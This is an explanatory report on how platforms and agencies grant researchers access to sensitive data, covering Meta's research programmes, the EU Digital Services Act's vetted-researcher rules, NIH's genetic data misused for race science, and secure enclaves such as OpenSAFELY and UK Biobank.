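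Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, the acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Levine said that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and complained that the company had cited the settlement without contacting the FTC first. Facebook had by then conceded that the settlement did not require the suspensions. It could still enforce its own ban on scraping, but it had to justify doing so as its own choice.

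### From CrowdTangle to the Content Library

CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, showed which public posts got the most likes, comments and shares. Journalists and researchers used it to follow rumours as they spread. It also brought Facebook awkward publicity, because lists compiled from its data often had right-wing American commentators at the top. Facebook objected that these lists measured reactions to posts, not how many people had seen them. The report that Giglietto used was part of the company's response.

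Meta broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in early 2022 and closed the service on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Researchers and civil society groups had asked it to wait until after the election. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that the Meta Content Library, launched in November 2023, was better.

The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and later also Threads. Applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit research institution and describe their project. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, a data archive at the University of Michigan, reviews the applications, so Meta does not choose the researchers itself. Approved researchers can search the library on a website or analyse it with their own code, which must run in a secure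 research enclave.

The library improves on CrowdTangle in some ways. It shows how many times people viewed a post, which CrowdTangle did not, and it includes comments. However, it excludes most journalists, who were among CrowdTangle's main users, because they work for commercial news organisations. A comparison in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in July 2024 found it less transparent and less accessible than CrowdTangle. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for requesting public data were too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

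Enclaves also make it harder to check published work. Fraxanet and colleagues, who worked in an earlier enclave, point out that other researchers may be unable to repeat their analysis, and that they might not be able to repeat it themselves if Meta withdrew their access or changed the data. Their agreement forbade them to share the data even with a journal that wanted to verify the findings, so the journal would have had to apply for access too.

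### Was privacy the reason?

Meta had good reason to be cautious, since it was already facing the consequences of one academic's misuse of its data and had little to gain from testing the law on behalf of others. The day after Social Science One's launch in July 2018, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called for the programme to be suspended, arguing that it would break an earlier FTC order by disclosing personal information without users' consent. King and Persily disagreed with Facebook's reading of the law, but conceded that "we would not be on the hook" if their own reading proved wrong.

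Facebook cited privacy, security and European data protection law as its reasons for holding data back. Critics suspected another motive, and an unnamed source told BuzzFeed News that the company feared what researchers might uncover. Francis argues that the dataset described in 2018 was already better protected in most respects than published census data, since it grouped people by state-sized regions and left out identifying information. He had co-founded a company with a rival method of anonymising data, so he was not neutral, but his argument about the original design does not depend on that method. Some researchers in the programme also asked why Facebook blurred the counts in their dataset when CrowdTangle showed exact reaction counts for public posts.

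Privacy is a plausible reason for adding noise to data on what people had read, but a weaker reason for suspending the Ad Observatory, which studied advertisers and whose volunteers had consented. It hardly explains the closure of CrowdTangle, which covered public posts, and Meta did not rely on privacy to justify that decision. The company may well have been sincere about privacy in 2018 and still have found it a convenient justification in 2021. Outsiders could not easily tell whether its concern was sincere, because Meta decided what counted as a privacy risk and what evidence they could see.

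In February 2020 King and Persily had called for regulators in Europe and the US to protect companies from legal risk when they share data with researchers, and to consider making such sharing compulsory. After the 2021 error Persily again called for regulation that would force companies to share data, and by then the European Union was drafting such a law.

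## The European Union's vetted researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, lets public authorities decide which researchers may see a platform's internal data. Once an authority approves a study, the platform must supply the data and can object on only two grounds. Applications opened in October 2025. More than ten months later, the authorities had approved none, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

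The rules are in Article 40, which applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) compare two routes to data. Researchers apply to the platform under paragraph 12 for data that anyone can see there, such as public posts. For other data, they apply under paragraph 4 to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. This second route could give them access to records of what individual users saw, the results of experiments with new features, and archives of moderated posts.

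On either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, a category that includes illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Researchers who want non-public data must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves them, they become "vetted researchers".

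### One application, from filing to refusal

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the researchers' own application failed. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not deliver reliably, and for non-public material, including TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators and content that users had reported.

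The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened, and filed with the Dutch regulator. Applicants may file in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion in an Irish procedure. Under Ireland's amended *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009), the regulator can demand more information from applicants, and it designates a vetted researcher only for the research named in the application.

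The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out what applicants have to submit and gives the regulator 80 working days to decide, or longer if it explains the delay. Coimisiún na Meán refused the TikTok application on 19 February 2026, at about the deadline. It found fault on five of the seven conditions:

| Condition | What the applicant submits | TikTok application |
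|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | Proof, such as an employment contract | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration | Failed: too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount and the duration | No objection reported |
| Security and confidentiality | The risks, and the measures against them | Failed: not shown sufficiently |
| Necessity of the data | Reasons for the data and the time frames | Failed: not justified enough |
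| Study of systemic risk | A description of the research | No objection reported |
| Free publication | A commitment | Failed: unclear what the team could publish without harming data protection |

The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does not seem to have objected to the purpose of the study. Most of the failures concerned evidence. For example, all three applicants worked full time at universities but could not prove it, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. Two members of the team had experience from a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, but the team applied before the regulator published its guidance, which they count among their own mistakes.

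### How the data would reach the researcher

When a regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the means of access and its start and end dates. The regulator chooses the means according to how sensitive the data is. It can let the researchers download the data to their own storage, or require a secure research enclave run by the platform or a third party. The enclave's operator must give each researcher an individual login, log what each researcher does, and provide enough computing power for the project.

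Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data and can suggest how researchers should access it, but neither binds the regulator. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial so far, so applicants have to guess what data a platform holds. Platforms also cannot impose their own rules on storage, deletion or standard analytical tools that would hinder the research, unless the regulator has included those rules in the request. Under its voluntary programmes, Meta set such terms itself.

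A platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. In the second case, the regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the chosen means of access already prevents it. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions.

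If the platform loses, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part and is not bound by the outcome, but if it agrees, the process can take another 65 working days. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a client note from the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that a platform that believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal under the Broadcasting Act as soon as the request arrives.

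### Public data and the fine against X

The lighter route has been open since 2023, and the platforms still judge its applicants. In the first year, researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, stalling and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin. The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and its cases on research access have so far concerned this route.

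On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches: misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The last accounted for €40 million of the fine.

The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, went through the part on researchers. Both had worked on complaints about platforms' data access, but their account relies on the Commission's findings, which drew partly on X's internal documents:

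- For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none.
- In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications.
- It named only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.
- It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. It gave them two weeks to answer, but repeatedly took more than a month to reply itself.

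X also rejected researchers for being outside the EU or having no institution, although paragraph 12 allows both. It interpreted "systemic risk" so narrowly that it could reject a study of election manipulation in several countries because some of them were outside the EU. Anyone could pay $5,000 a month for equivalent access to the data it withheld. While the rules were being drafted, platforms had argued that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, but Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data.

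The Commission also found that X's contractual ban on scraping contradicted the law. Facebook had relied on a similar ban when it suspended the Ad Observatory's researchers in 2021. The Commission reads the law as allowing researchers who meet the conditions to scrape public data without asking first. A platform could still block them, and they would then have to show it that they qualify.

Researchers will wait longer for access to X's data. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The deadline falls in January 2027, more than three years after the duty began. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, avoided a similar decision by making binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against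 TikTok and Meta. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Forty-nine applications

Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 of the 116 researchers Coimisiún na Meán surveyed in 2025 intended to apply for vetted access within the first year, with 602 applications between them. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms.

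In June, Matheson wrote that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a request for data, and knew of one reported refusal. On 16 September, Weller said that regulators had still approved nothing. By then the standard 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications, so the regulators must have refused or delayed every one that the applicants had not withdrawn. The number of refusals is harder to determine, because regulators must publish a summary of each request they send to a platform but not of the applications they turn down.

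A shortage of staff may explain some of the delay. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by autumn 2025, so most decisions fall to one regulator, which puts several rounds of questions to applicants before it considers approval. Regulators elsewhere can help by assessing applications first, but they are short of staff too. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported that Germany planned no new posts for its regulator's platform work, although the regulator had far fewer staff than it needed.

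Goanta and Iamnitchi describe an "incredibly high burden of proof", but think strict safeguards are right for data that could expose weaknesses in European elections and public life. They advise treating the application as a legal filing by the university and involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also warn that incomplete applications waste places in a long queue. The advice is sensible but favours universities that have such staff available. A study that needs data from several platforms also requires a separate application for each.

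According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), approved researchers may not show the data to a journal's reviewers, use it for a second project or share it with a new colleague without another application. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that the most sensitive work may need new forms of peer review, since outsiders could not check it in the usual way.

### What remains on trust

Regulators can check some of the seven conditions much better than others. An employer can confirm an affiliation, and a funder can confirm a grant. Independence from commercial interests is harder to establish, because no document can prove that a researcher has no undisclosed client. The delegated act gives a signed declaration as an example of sufficient evidence. Coimisiún na Meán seems to expect more, since it says that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough and it faulted the TikTok team on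 this point.

The procedure would still have made things harder for Aleksandr Kogan. To get longer access in May 2014, he would have had to disclose his talks with SCL or sign a false declaration. But if he had applied in November 2013, before Cambridge Analytica approached him, he could have truthfully declared his independence and been approved. The regulator would then have needed a way to notice that his purpose had changed.

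The delegated act does not provide for routine inspections of researchers after approval. Platforms must tell the regulator within three working days when access starts and ends, but do not have to report what researchers do in between. The regulator can investigate on its own initiative or after a tip. According to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, if the regulator finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, it must end the access after giving the researcher a chance to respond.

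The means of access determines how much an investigation could find and how much the regulator could still undo. In an enclave, investigators could see from the logs what the researcher had done, and closing the account would cut off the data. If the researcher had downloaded the data, the regulator could order an end to access but could not be sure of recovering every copy. Facebook had the same problem with Cambridge Analytica. The regulator would still have a clear breach to act on, because approval covers only named people and one project.

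### From platform data to AI models

Article 40 already covers one major AI service, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. Weller found the label odd but attributed it to the DSA's lack of a category for AI services. The designation lets researchers apply for data about ChatGPT, and some of the 49 earlier applications concerned AI features on other platforms. But Article 40 gives access to data that a company holds. The delegated act's examples include user activity, moderation records and tests of new features, and none of them involves fine-tuning a model or inspecting its weights. A separate EU code of practice for AI covers evaluators' access to models.

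Some parts of the procedure resemble researchers' proposals for AI models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would also have regulators decide who gets access, and Bucknall and Trager's "minimally sufficient access" would match the means of access to the project. Logged enclaves could serve either purpose.

The publication rule would be harder to transfer. Free publication suits a study of how a chatbot answers voters' questions, but a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers if published in full. The seven conditions mainly cover the researcher's independence and the protection of the data, and none requires checking whether the findings could be dangerous. The delegated act allows regulators extra time when sharing data might threaten the EU's security, but it includes no guidance on how to judge that risk.

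## Children's genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, reviews the purpose of requests for its restricted genetic data. Even so, it gave data on about 20,000 American children to Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University whose collaborators wanted to link race to intelligence. The data came in two datasets, and NIH was already investigating Pesta's use of the first when it approved his request for the second.

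*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), published in *The New York Times*, gives a full account. The first dataset came from a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The second came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 11,000 children across the country with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. Its organisers had promised families to guard the data closely.

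### Controlled access

NIH calls its system controlled access. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* explains the procedure for dbGaP, the database of genotypes and phenotypes that held the Philadelphia data. Only permanent staff at the level of a professor or senior researcher may apply, though students can work on the data under their supervision. The applicant describes the project in a paragraph or two, and an official who can legally bind the university co-signs the request.

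A data access committee at NIH then checks the project against the limits attached to the data, such as a rule that it be used only for research on one disease. The committee can ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the research might stigmatise a group. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher reports on the work and either renews the project or closes it.

The researcher, the university and NIH are also bound by a data use agreement. NIH revised its terms on 25 January 2025:

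- The university certifies that the description of the research is "truthful and accurate". The previous agreement had no such clause.
- Researchers may use the data only for the approved project, and need NIH's written approval to share it with anyone outside the request.
- Researchers state that they know of no significant potential for the work to harm participants or the groups they belong to, for example through stigma. If they learn of any, they must tell NIH within 24 hours. This is also new.
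- They must report any violation within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days.
- When the project ends, they destroy the data, except for encrypted copies needed to support their published results.

Researchers must also attest that their computer systems meet a federal security standard, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). Most of these safeguards are statements by the applicant or the applicant's employer. The limit on purpose and the ban on sharing were already in force when Pesta applied.

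### Three requests and a sabbatical

The ABCD Study says that Pesta's application for its data was misleading, but its public statements do not quote the application. His earlier requests, for the Philadelphia data, are better documented because he sued his university after it fired him. The Sixth Circuit's *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), the federal appeals court's ruling against him, describes what he told NIH in 2018 and what he told the university:

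| Date in 2018 | Recipient | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | NIH | Differences in cognitive ability between the sexes |
| 15 July | NIH | Whether ancestry predicts mental health |
| 11 September | University, for a paid sabbatical | Why some people and groups are smarter than others, and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability |
| 19 September | NIH | How well genetic scores for education and schizophrenia work across ethnic groups |

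Pesta drafted the requests with John Fuerst, a graduate student. In March 2018 Fuerst wrote to him that asking about sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence, which the group did not expect NIH to allow. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger in the group, suggested in another email that they "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms". Pesta denies misleading NIH.

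On 30 August 2019 the three men and a fourth author, Jordan Lasker, published *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*. It argued that genes might partly explain the difference in average test scores between Black and white Americans. Other scientists objected that the paper discounted non-genetic explanations. Its only information on the families' social circumstances was the parents' education.

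Pesta's defence relies on his third request to NIH, which named intelligence as a trait of interest and proposed separate analyses of white and African American samples. Kelly (2026), Pesta's lawyer, argues in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that NIH had approved the research under the third request but punished Pesta for it under the second. The university's research integrity officer partly supported this reading in testimony.

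The court was not persuaded. The third request proposed to compare methods of constructing genetic scores, but the paper drew conclusions about the causes of racial differences. Pesta had also told NIH in September 2019 that he had not yet written about those methods. Still, the request mentioned race and intelligence, so the committee had some reason to ask him what he planned.

### Approval during an investigation

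Geneticists and other researchers outside the university read the paper and complained in September 2019. On 19 September NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work on the Philadelphia data and explain himself. Yet NIH renewed his third request that December, and about a year after the order it approved his request for the ABCD data. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why.

The university's signature was not an effective safeguard either. University officials had learned from the complaint that Pesta might have uploaded children's data to a foreign website, but they continued to certify his compliance on later requests and renewals. The court said they were negligent at most.

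NIH announced its findings in May 2021, 20 months after the complaint. It found that Pesta had done research that his second request did not cover, and had uploaded genetic data without permission to a server in the Netherlands that predicts skin, hair and eye colour. It also found that he had not reported the paper when he renewed his access, the day before it was published. For the first finding, NIH relied on a report that Pesta had filed when he closed the project.

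NIH barred him from its controlled data for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever given a researcher. Cleveland State fired him in 2022. The courts held that the university fired him for how he had handled the data, not for what the paper concluded. In 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

By then others had the ABCD data. *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, the ABCD Study's reply to the *Times*, says that Pesta shared the data with an unauthorised person, who later published material based on it. The reply does not name this person, but McIntire's account suggests it was Fuerst. Fuerst's co-authors have included a professor in Russia and a freelance researcher in China, neither of whom was eligible for the data. In 2023 Fuerst published a ranking of American ethnic groups by children's IQ scores, in which some groups had fewer than 30 children.

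The study's organisers found out when a researcher told them about social media posts, according to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*. In both cases, outsiders raised the alarm after seeing the results. By January 2026, charts made from the data had reached hundreds of thousands of people on X, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok were citing some of the group's papers.

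### Sixty-three incidents

McIntire found at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which data from NIH's 28 human genomic repositories went to researchers improperly, was used for unapproved purposes or became vulnerable to theft. NIH says it approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, so there was about one known incident for every 1,500 approvals, or 0.07%.

The article does not break the 63 down by type, but two official lists cover most of the period. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes 38 cases up to July 2018. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 40 more up to May 2024. Sorted into roughly comparable groups, they look like this:

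| Type of violation | 2007 to July 2018 | July 2018 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the approved request or the limits on reuse | 7 | 10 |
| Approved users sharing or mishandling data | 6 | 3 |
| Errors in data that researchers submitted | 7 | 3 |
| Security failures | 7, including publication before an agreed date | 7 |
| NIH's own mistakes, and other cases | 11 | 7 |
| Failure to cite the database | None listed | 10 |
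| Total | 38 | 40 |

The lists add up to more than 63, perhaps because they include minor breaches such as missing citations. In about a fifth of the cases, as in Pesta's, a researcher did work that NIH had not approved. Not all of these researchers were dishonest, and one noticed the error and reported it. NIH made many of the early mistakes itself. Its committees twice approved requests by accident, and a software bug once recorded a refusal as an approval.

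The rate of 0.07% is close to NIH's earlier figure of 0.1%. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* bases that figure on the first 38 cases and 42,292 approved requests. But the number of approvals is uncertain. GAO reports about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, of which NIH approved around 78%, or some 37,000. That is hard to reconcile with 92,000 approvals since 2007 unless the two figures count requests differently.

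A more serious problem is that the rate includes only known violations. GAO found that NIH learned of the later violations from researchers' annual reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers. NIH did not routinely audit whether researchers encrypted the data or restricted access to their servers. Someone who lies on an application can also lie in an annual report, so the low rate is better evidence about careless researchers who admit violations than about deceptive ones.

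### A false affiliation in 2024

In 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained ABCD data by pretending to belong to an American university. McIntire learned of this from a former NIH official and from Terry Jernigan, the study's co-director, whom NIH had informed. US rules forbade sharing the data with people in China because a hostile government could use it for blackmail or to recruit spies.

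Unlike Pesta, who really was a professor, this applicant lied about who they were. NIH could have discovered the lie by asking the university. NIH says it has since made changes that will prevent this type of incident, but McIntire's article does not describe them.

NIH had separately told its committees in April 2024 to reject all new requests from China, Russia and four other countries. According to GAO, it did so after a few requests raised doubts about the applicants' identities or motives. Requests from these countries made up about 7% of the total in 2023, and NIH approved them at about the same rate as others. The ban therefore probably keeps out many legitimate scientists, and people can try to get around it by inventing an American employer.

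### What open sharing produced

The ABCD Study objected to parts of the *Times* article, saying that it wrongly credited Pesta with 16 papers using the study's data when he had published none. McIntire attributes at least 16 papers to the group as a whole, and notes that NIH suspended Pesta before he had published anything from the ABCD data. The correction bears on Pesta's own responsibility, but it also confirms that the data had passed to someone NIH never approved.

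The study also stressed that nobody outside it had received names, addresses, phone numbers or birthdays. In its answers to families' questions, the ABCD Study called the affair "improper data sharing, access, and analyses" and not a breach of confidentiality. Withholding identifying details helps protect families from identity theft and exposure, but it doesn't prevent the harm these papers did by making claims about whole racial groups. Several parents told McIntire that they would never have let their children take part if they had known the data could be used this way.

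The organisers had decided not to tell families about the misuse, partly to avoid distressing them or drawing attention to the papers. Families learned of it from the *Times*, and the organisers then wrote to them.

Open sharing has also led to more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles, according to the study, on subjects such as early signs of depression and how long teenagers spend on social media during school hours. That total does not separate outside researchers' work from that of the study's own scientists. For the wider NIH database, NIH once counted more than 920 publications from reused data after about 20,000 approvals. Refusing every doubtful applicant would have prevented some of this work.

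### Would a better form have caught it?

NIH has since moved the ABCD data to a new platform, the NIH Brain Development Cohorts Data Hub. Applicants must belong to an accredited institution, have no history of data misuse or scientific misconduct, take training in responsible data use and pass a test. They may store and process the data only on highly secure computers.

These rules would probably not have stopped Pesta in 2020. He worked at a real university and could have passed a test. NIH did not announce its findings until the following year, so his record was still clean. Asking about open investigations would have caught him, but NIH already knew about his and only needed to tell the people reviewing his request.

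The new statement about stigma might not have worked either. Pesta told McIntire that he wanted to help Black people by finding the cause of differences in IQ scores, so he could have signed it sincerely. It would have been more useful for NIH to ask him directly whether he would compare intelligence between races. If he had lied, NIH could have punished him for a plainly false answer without arguing over which of three vague requests covered the paper.

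NIH could have learned most by comparing Pesta's answers with other evidence. Eight days before his third request, he had given his university an honest description of the project to get a sabbatical. The university approved both the sabbatical and his requests to NIH, but apparently nobody compared the description with the requests. His funding was another clue. McIntire reported that the Pioneer Fund, a longtime backer of eugenics research, gave tens of thousands of dollars to a foundation that Pesta and Fuerst had set up. The European Union requires its vetted researchers to disclose their funding, but a similar rule might not have helped NIH, since Pesta had not told even his university about the foundation.

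In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, the bioethicist Derrington warns that closer scrutiny of purposes, which involves judging whether a research question is appropriate, leaves the system open to bias and political change. NIH has already changed its own guidance. Within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, it removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research for one large genetic database. Derrington suggests, among other safeguards, that researchers analyse data on a central platform and download little or none of it.

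### Orders to destroy the data

NIH's usual remedy is to ask researchers to delete the data they have, which seems to work when they want to keep their access. After one team mistakenly submitted data on 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing, NIH asked the 64 approved users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies, and all 64 confirmed that they had.

Pesta also said he had destroyed the data, but he and Fuerst had analysed the Philadelphia data on a computer at Pesta's home, and he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy. When NIH rejected Pesta's appeal in August 2021, it noted that Fuerst apparently still had Philadelphia data and refused to destroy it. As a graduate student, Fuerst could not have applied for access himself, so a ban would have had little effect on him. He and his colleagues went on publishing, and their 2024 book mentions the ABCD Study about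 200 times.

The study contacted journal editors, but they have no control over the blogs and preprint sites where much of the material appeared. In 2025, GAO recommended that NIH actively monitor researchers' compliance instead of waiting for reports, and NIH agreed. That December, NIH (2025) cited the GAO report when it proposed a new policy for controlled-access data. Monitoring could help NIH find another copy sooner, but NIH has no agreement with the people who already hold the existing copy.

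## Secure research enclaves, from health records to AI models

Researchers who work in a secure research enclave leave with only their results, so nobody has to recover copies of the data later. OpenSAFELY, which analyses patient records in England, has worked this way since 2020. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, instead let approved researchers download data for twelve years. It then moved most of them to an online platform with no checks on what they took away. In April 2026, sellers offered participants' data on a Chinese marketplace. Enclaves for AI models are newer, and they protect a model's weights better than they prevent misuse of its answers.

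### The Five Safes

British data holders usually design enclaves around the Five Safes, a framework that began at the Office for National Statistics as a description of its laboratory for confidential data. It divides a decision about access into five questions:

- **Safe projects:** is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the holder trust these users to handle it properly?
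- **Safe data:** how much could the data reveal about individuals?
- **Safe settings:** does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes?
- **Safe outputs:** could the published results give away anything confidential?

The framework's website, Five Safes, advises designers to work on each question separately but to judge the system on all five together. A strong answer to one can make up for a weak answer to another. For example, if a statistics office publishes a file for anyone to use, it controls neither the people nor the setting, so the data must reveal almost nothing confidential. A purpose declaration helps with the first question and partly with the second, but not with the other three.

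### One study through OpenSAFELY

The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute built OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse the GP records of about 58 million people. The records stay with the organisations that already stored them, and NHS England is legally responsible for their use. The platform's first study, on who was most likely to die of Covid-19, covered 17 million adults and appeared in *Nature* in 2020.

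A team with a similar question today would need approval from NHS England and OpenSAFELY, as the developer Eli Holderness explained in an interview with GOTO. The team would then write a short definition of the data it needs, such as each adult's age, sex, diagnoses and date of death. The software uses this definition to generate a dummy dataset with the right columns but random contents. The researchers write their analysis in a standard statistical language and test it on the dummy data until it runs without errors.

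They then submit the code through a website, and OpenSAFELY runs it as a "job" on the real records inside a secure environment. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), a public dashboard shows what each job does, who requested it and when it ran. However, Holderness said that researchers can keep the code private until they publish a paper, so outsiders may have to wait to see exactly what a job did.

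The results, mostly tables and graphs, first appear in Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure environment. Before asking for their release, the researchers must remove anything that could identify a patient. If a table showed that one man in his nineties with a rare disease had died in a particular week, they might count him as part of a larger group. Trained output checkers then review each file and either release it or ask for changes. The Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023) gave a target of seven days for a reply. Released results go to the project's members before they become public.

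This protection prevents researchers from seeing individual records. The RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) record participants' point that researchers need to look at individual events to judge their quality, since real patient records are messy. Dummy data cannot replace this because random values do not reproduce the errors and odd patterns of real ones. The law also limited the platform to Covid-19 research until 2025, when new government directions opened it to any healthcare topic on a pilot basis.

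Still, the design has won over some groups that objected to earlier plans for national analysis of GP data. OpenSAFELY lists the British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaign medConfidential among its supporters.

The same design would have prevented Aleksandr Kogan from giving profiles to Cambridge Analytica and Bryan Pesta's collaborator from keeping a copy of the data. But it might not have stopped Pesta's paper. Average test scores by ancestry don't identify anyone, so they could pass an output check that covers only personal information. Someone would have had to catch the project at the approval stage or notice it in the log.

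### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank also followed the Five Safes when it opened to researchers in 2012. It removed names and other direct identifiers from the data, vetted researchers and institutions, and approved only health research in the public interest. For safe settings, it relied on a contract requiring institutions to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. For safe outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications. These last two measures depended on researchers keeping their promises, because the data was on their own computers.

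The online platform opened in 2021, mainly because the volunteers' complete genomes were too large for most researchers to download. Researchers could still download other data until 2024. By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies, according to the oversight committee's report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default and blocked downloads of the data files it supplied. Researchers could still download files they had created themselves, because they needed their results. Nobody checked whether those files were results, so a user could break the rules by altering a table of participants, saving it as an analysis and downloading it.

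UK Biobank had been told about this. In April 2025, medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter from some of the platform's users, which warned that "a nefarious user could trivially export data" in several ways and said that UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this.

### What reached the marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings that mentioned it. Most of them offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants:

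| What the seller offered | Where UK Biobank traced the data | How it got out |
|---|---|---|
| Records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measures, with a screenshot of participants' data | The screenshot to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital; a dataset obtained from the seller to one at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Not established |
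| Data including some health outcomes | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not on the project used a registered researcher's account |

The explanations in the last column come from the project leaders, and the committee acknowledged that UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify them. It did not know the sellers' identities or motives. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although its own contractor and the Beijing hospital both obtained some while investigating. The platform's operator monitored unusual downloads, and UK Biobank searched the internet for exposed data, but neither measure had led it to the listings.

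The hospitals were real and UK Biobank had approved their projects, so a stricter review of stated purposes would probably have made no difference. In the two cases that have been explained, someone UK Biobank had never vetted ended up with the access. An output check could have stopped the files from leaving, but it would not have shown who was using the account. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that oversight must continue after approval, and that technical measures such as audit logs need institutions accountable for what happens to the data later.

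Honest researchers also leaked data. Journals encouraged researchers to publish their computer code, and during 2025 a growing number posted participants' data by mistake when they did so. UK Biobank suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness. An enclave addresses this problem better than training researchers does, because they can't accidentally post data they have no local copy of.

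### What UK Biobank changed

UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April 2026, the day the minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons about the listings. It banned the Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji hospitals, and Alibaba removed the listings. The committee made nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team, audits of whether researchers had deleted old data, and a check on everything that leaves the platform.

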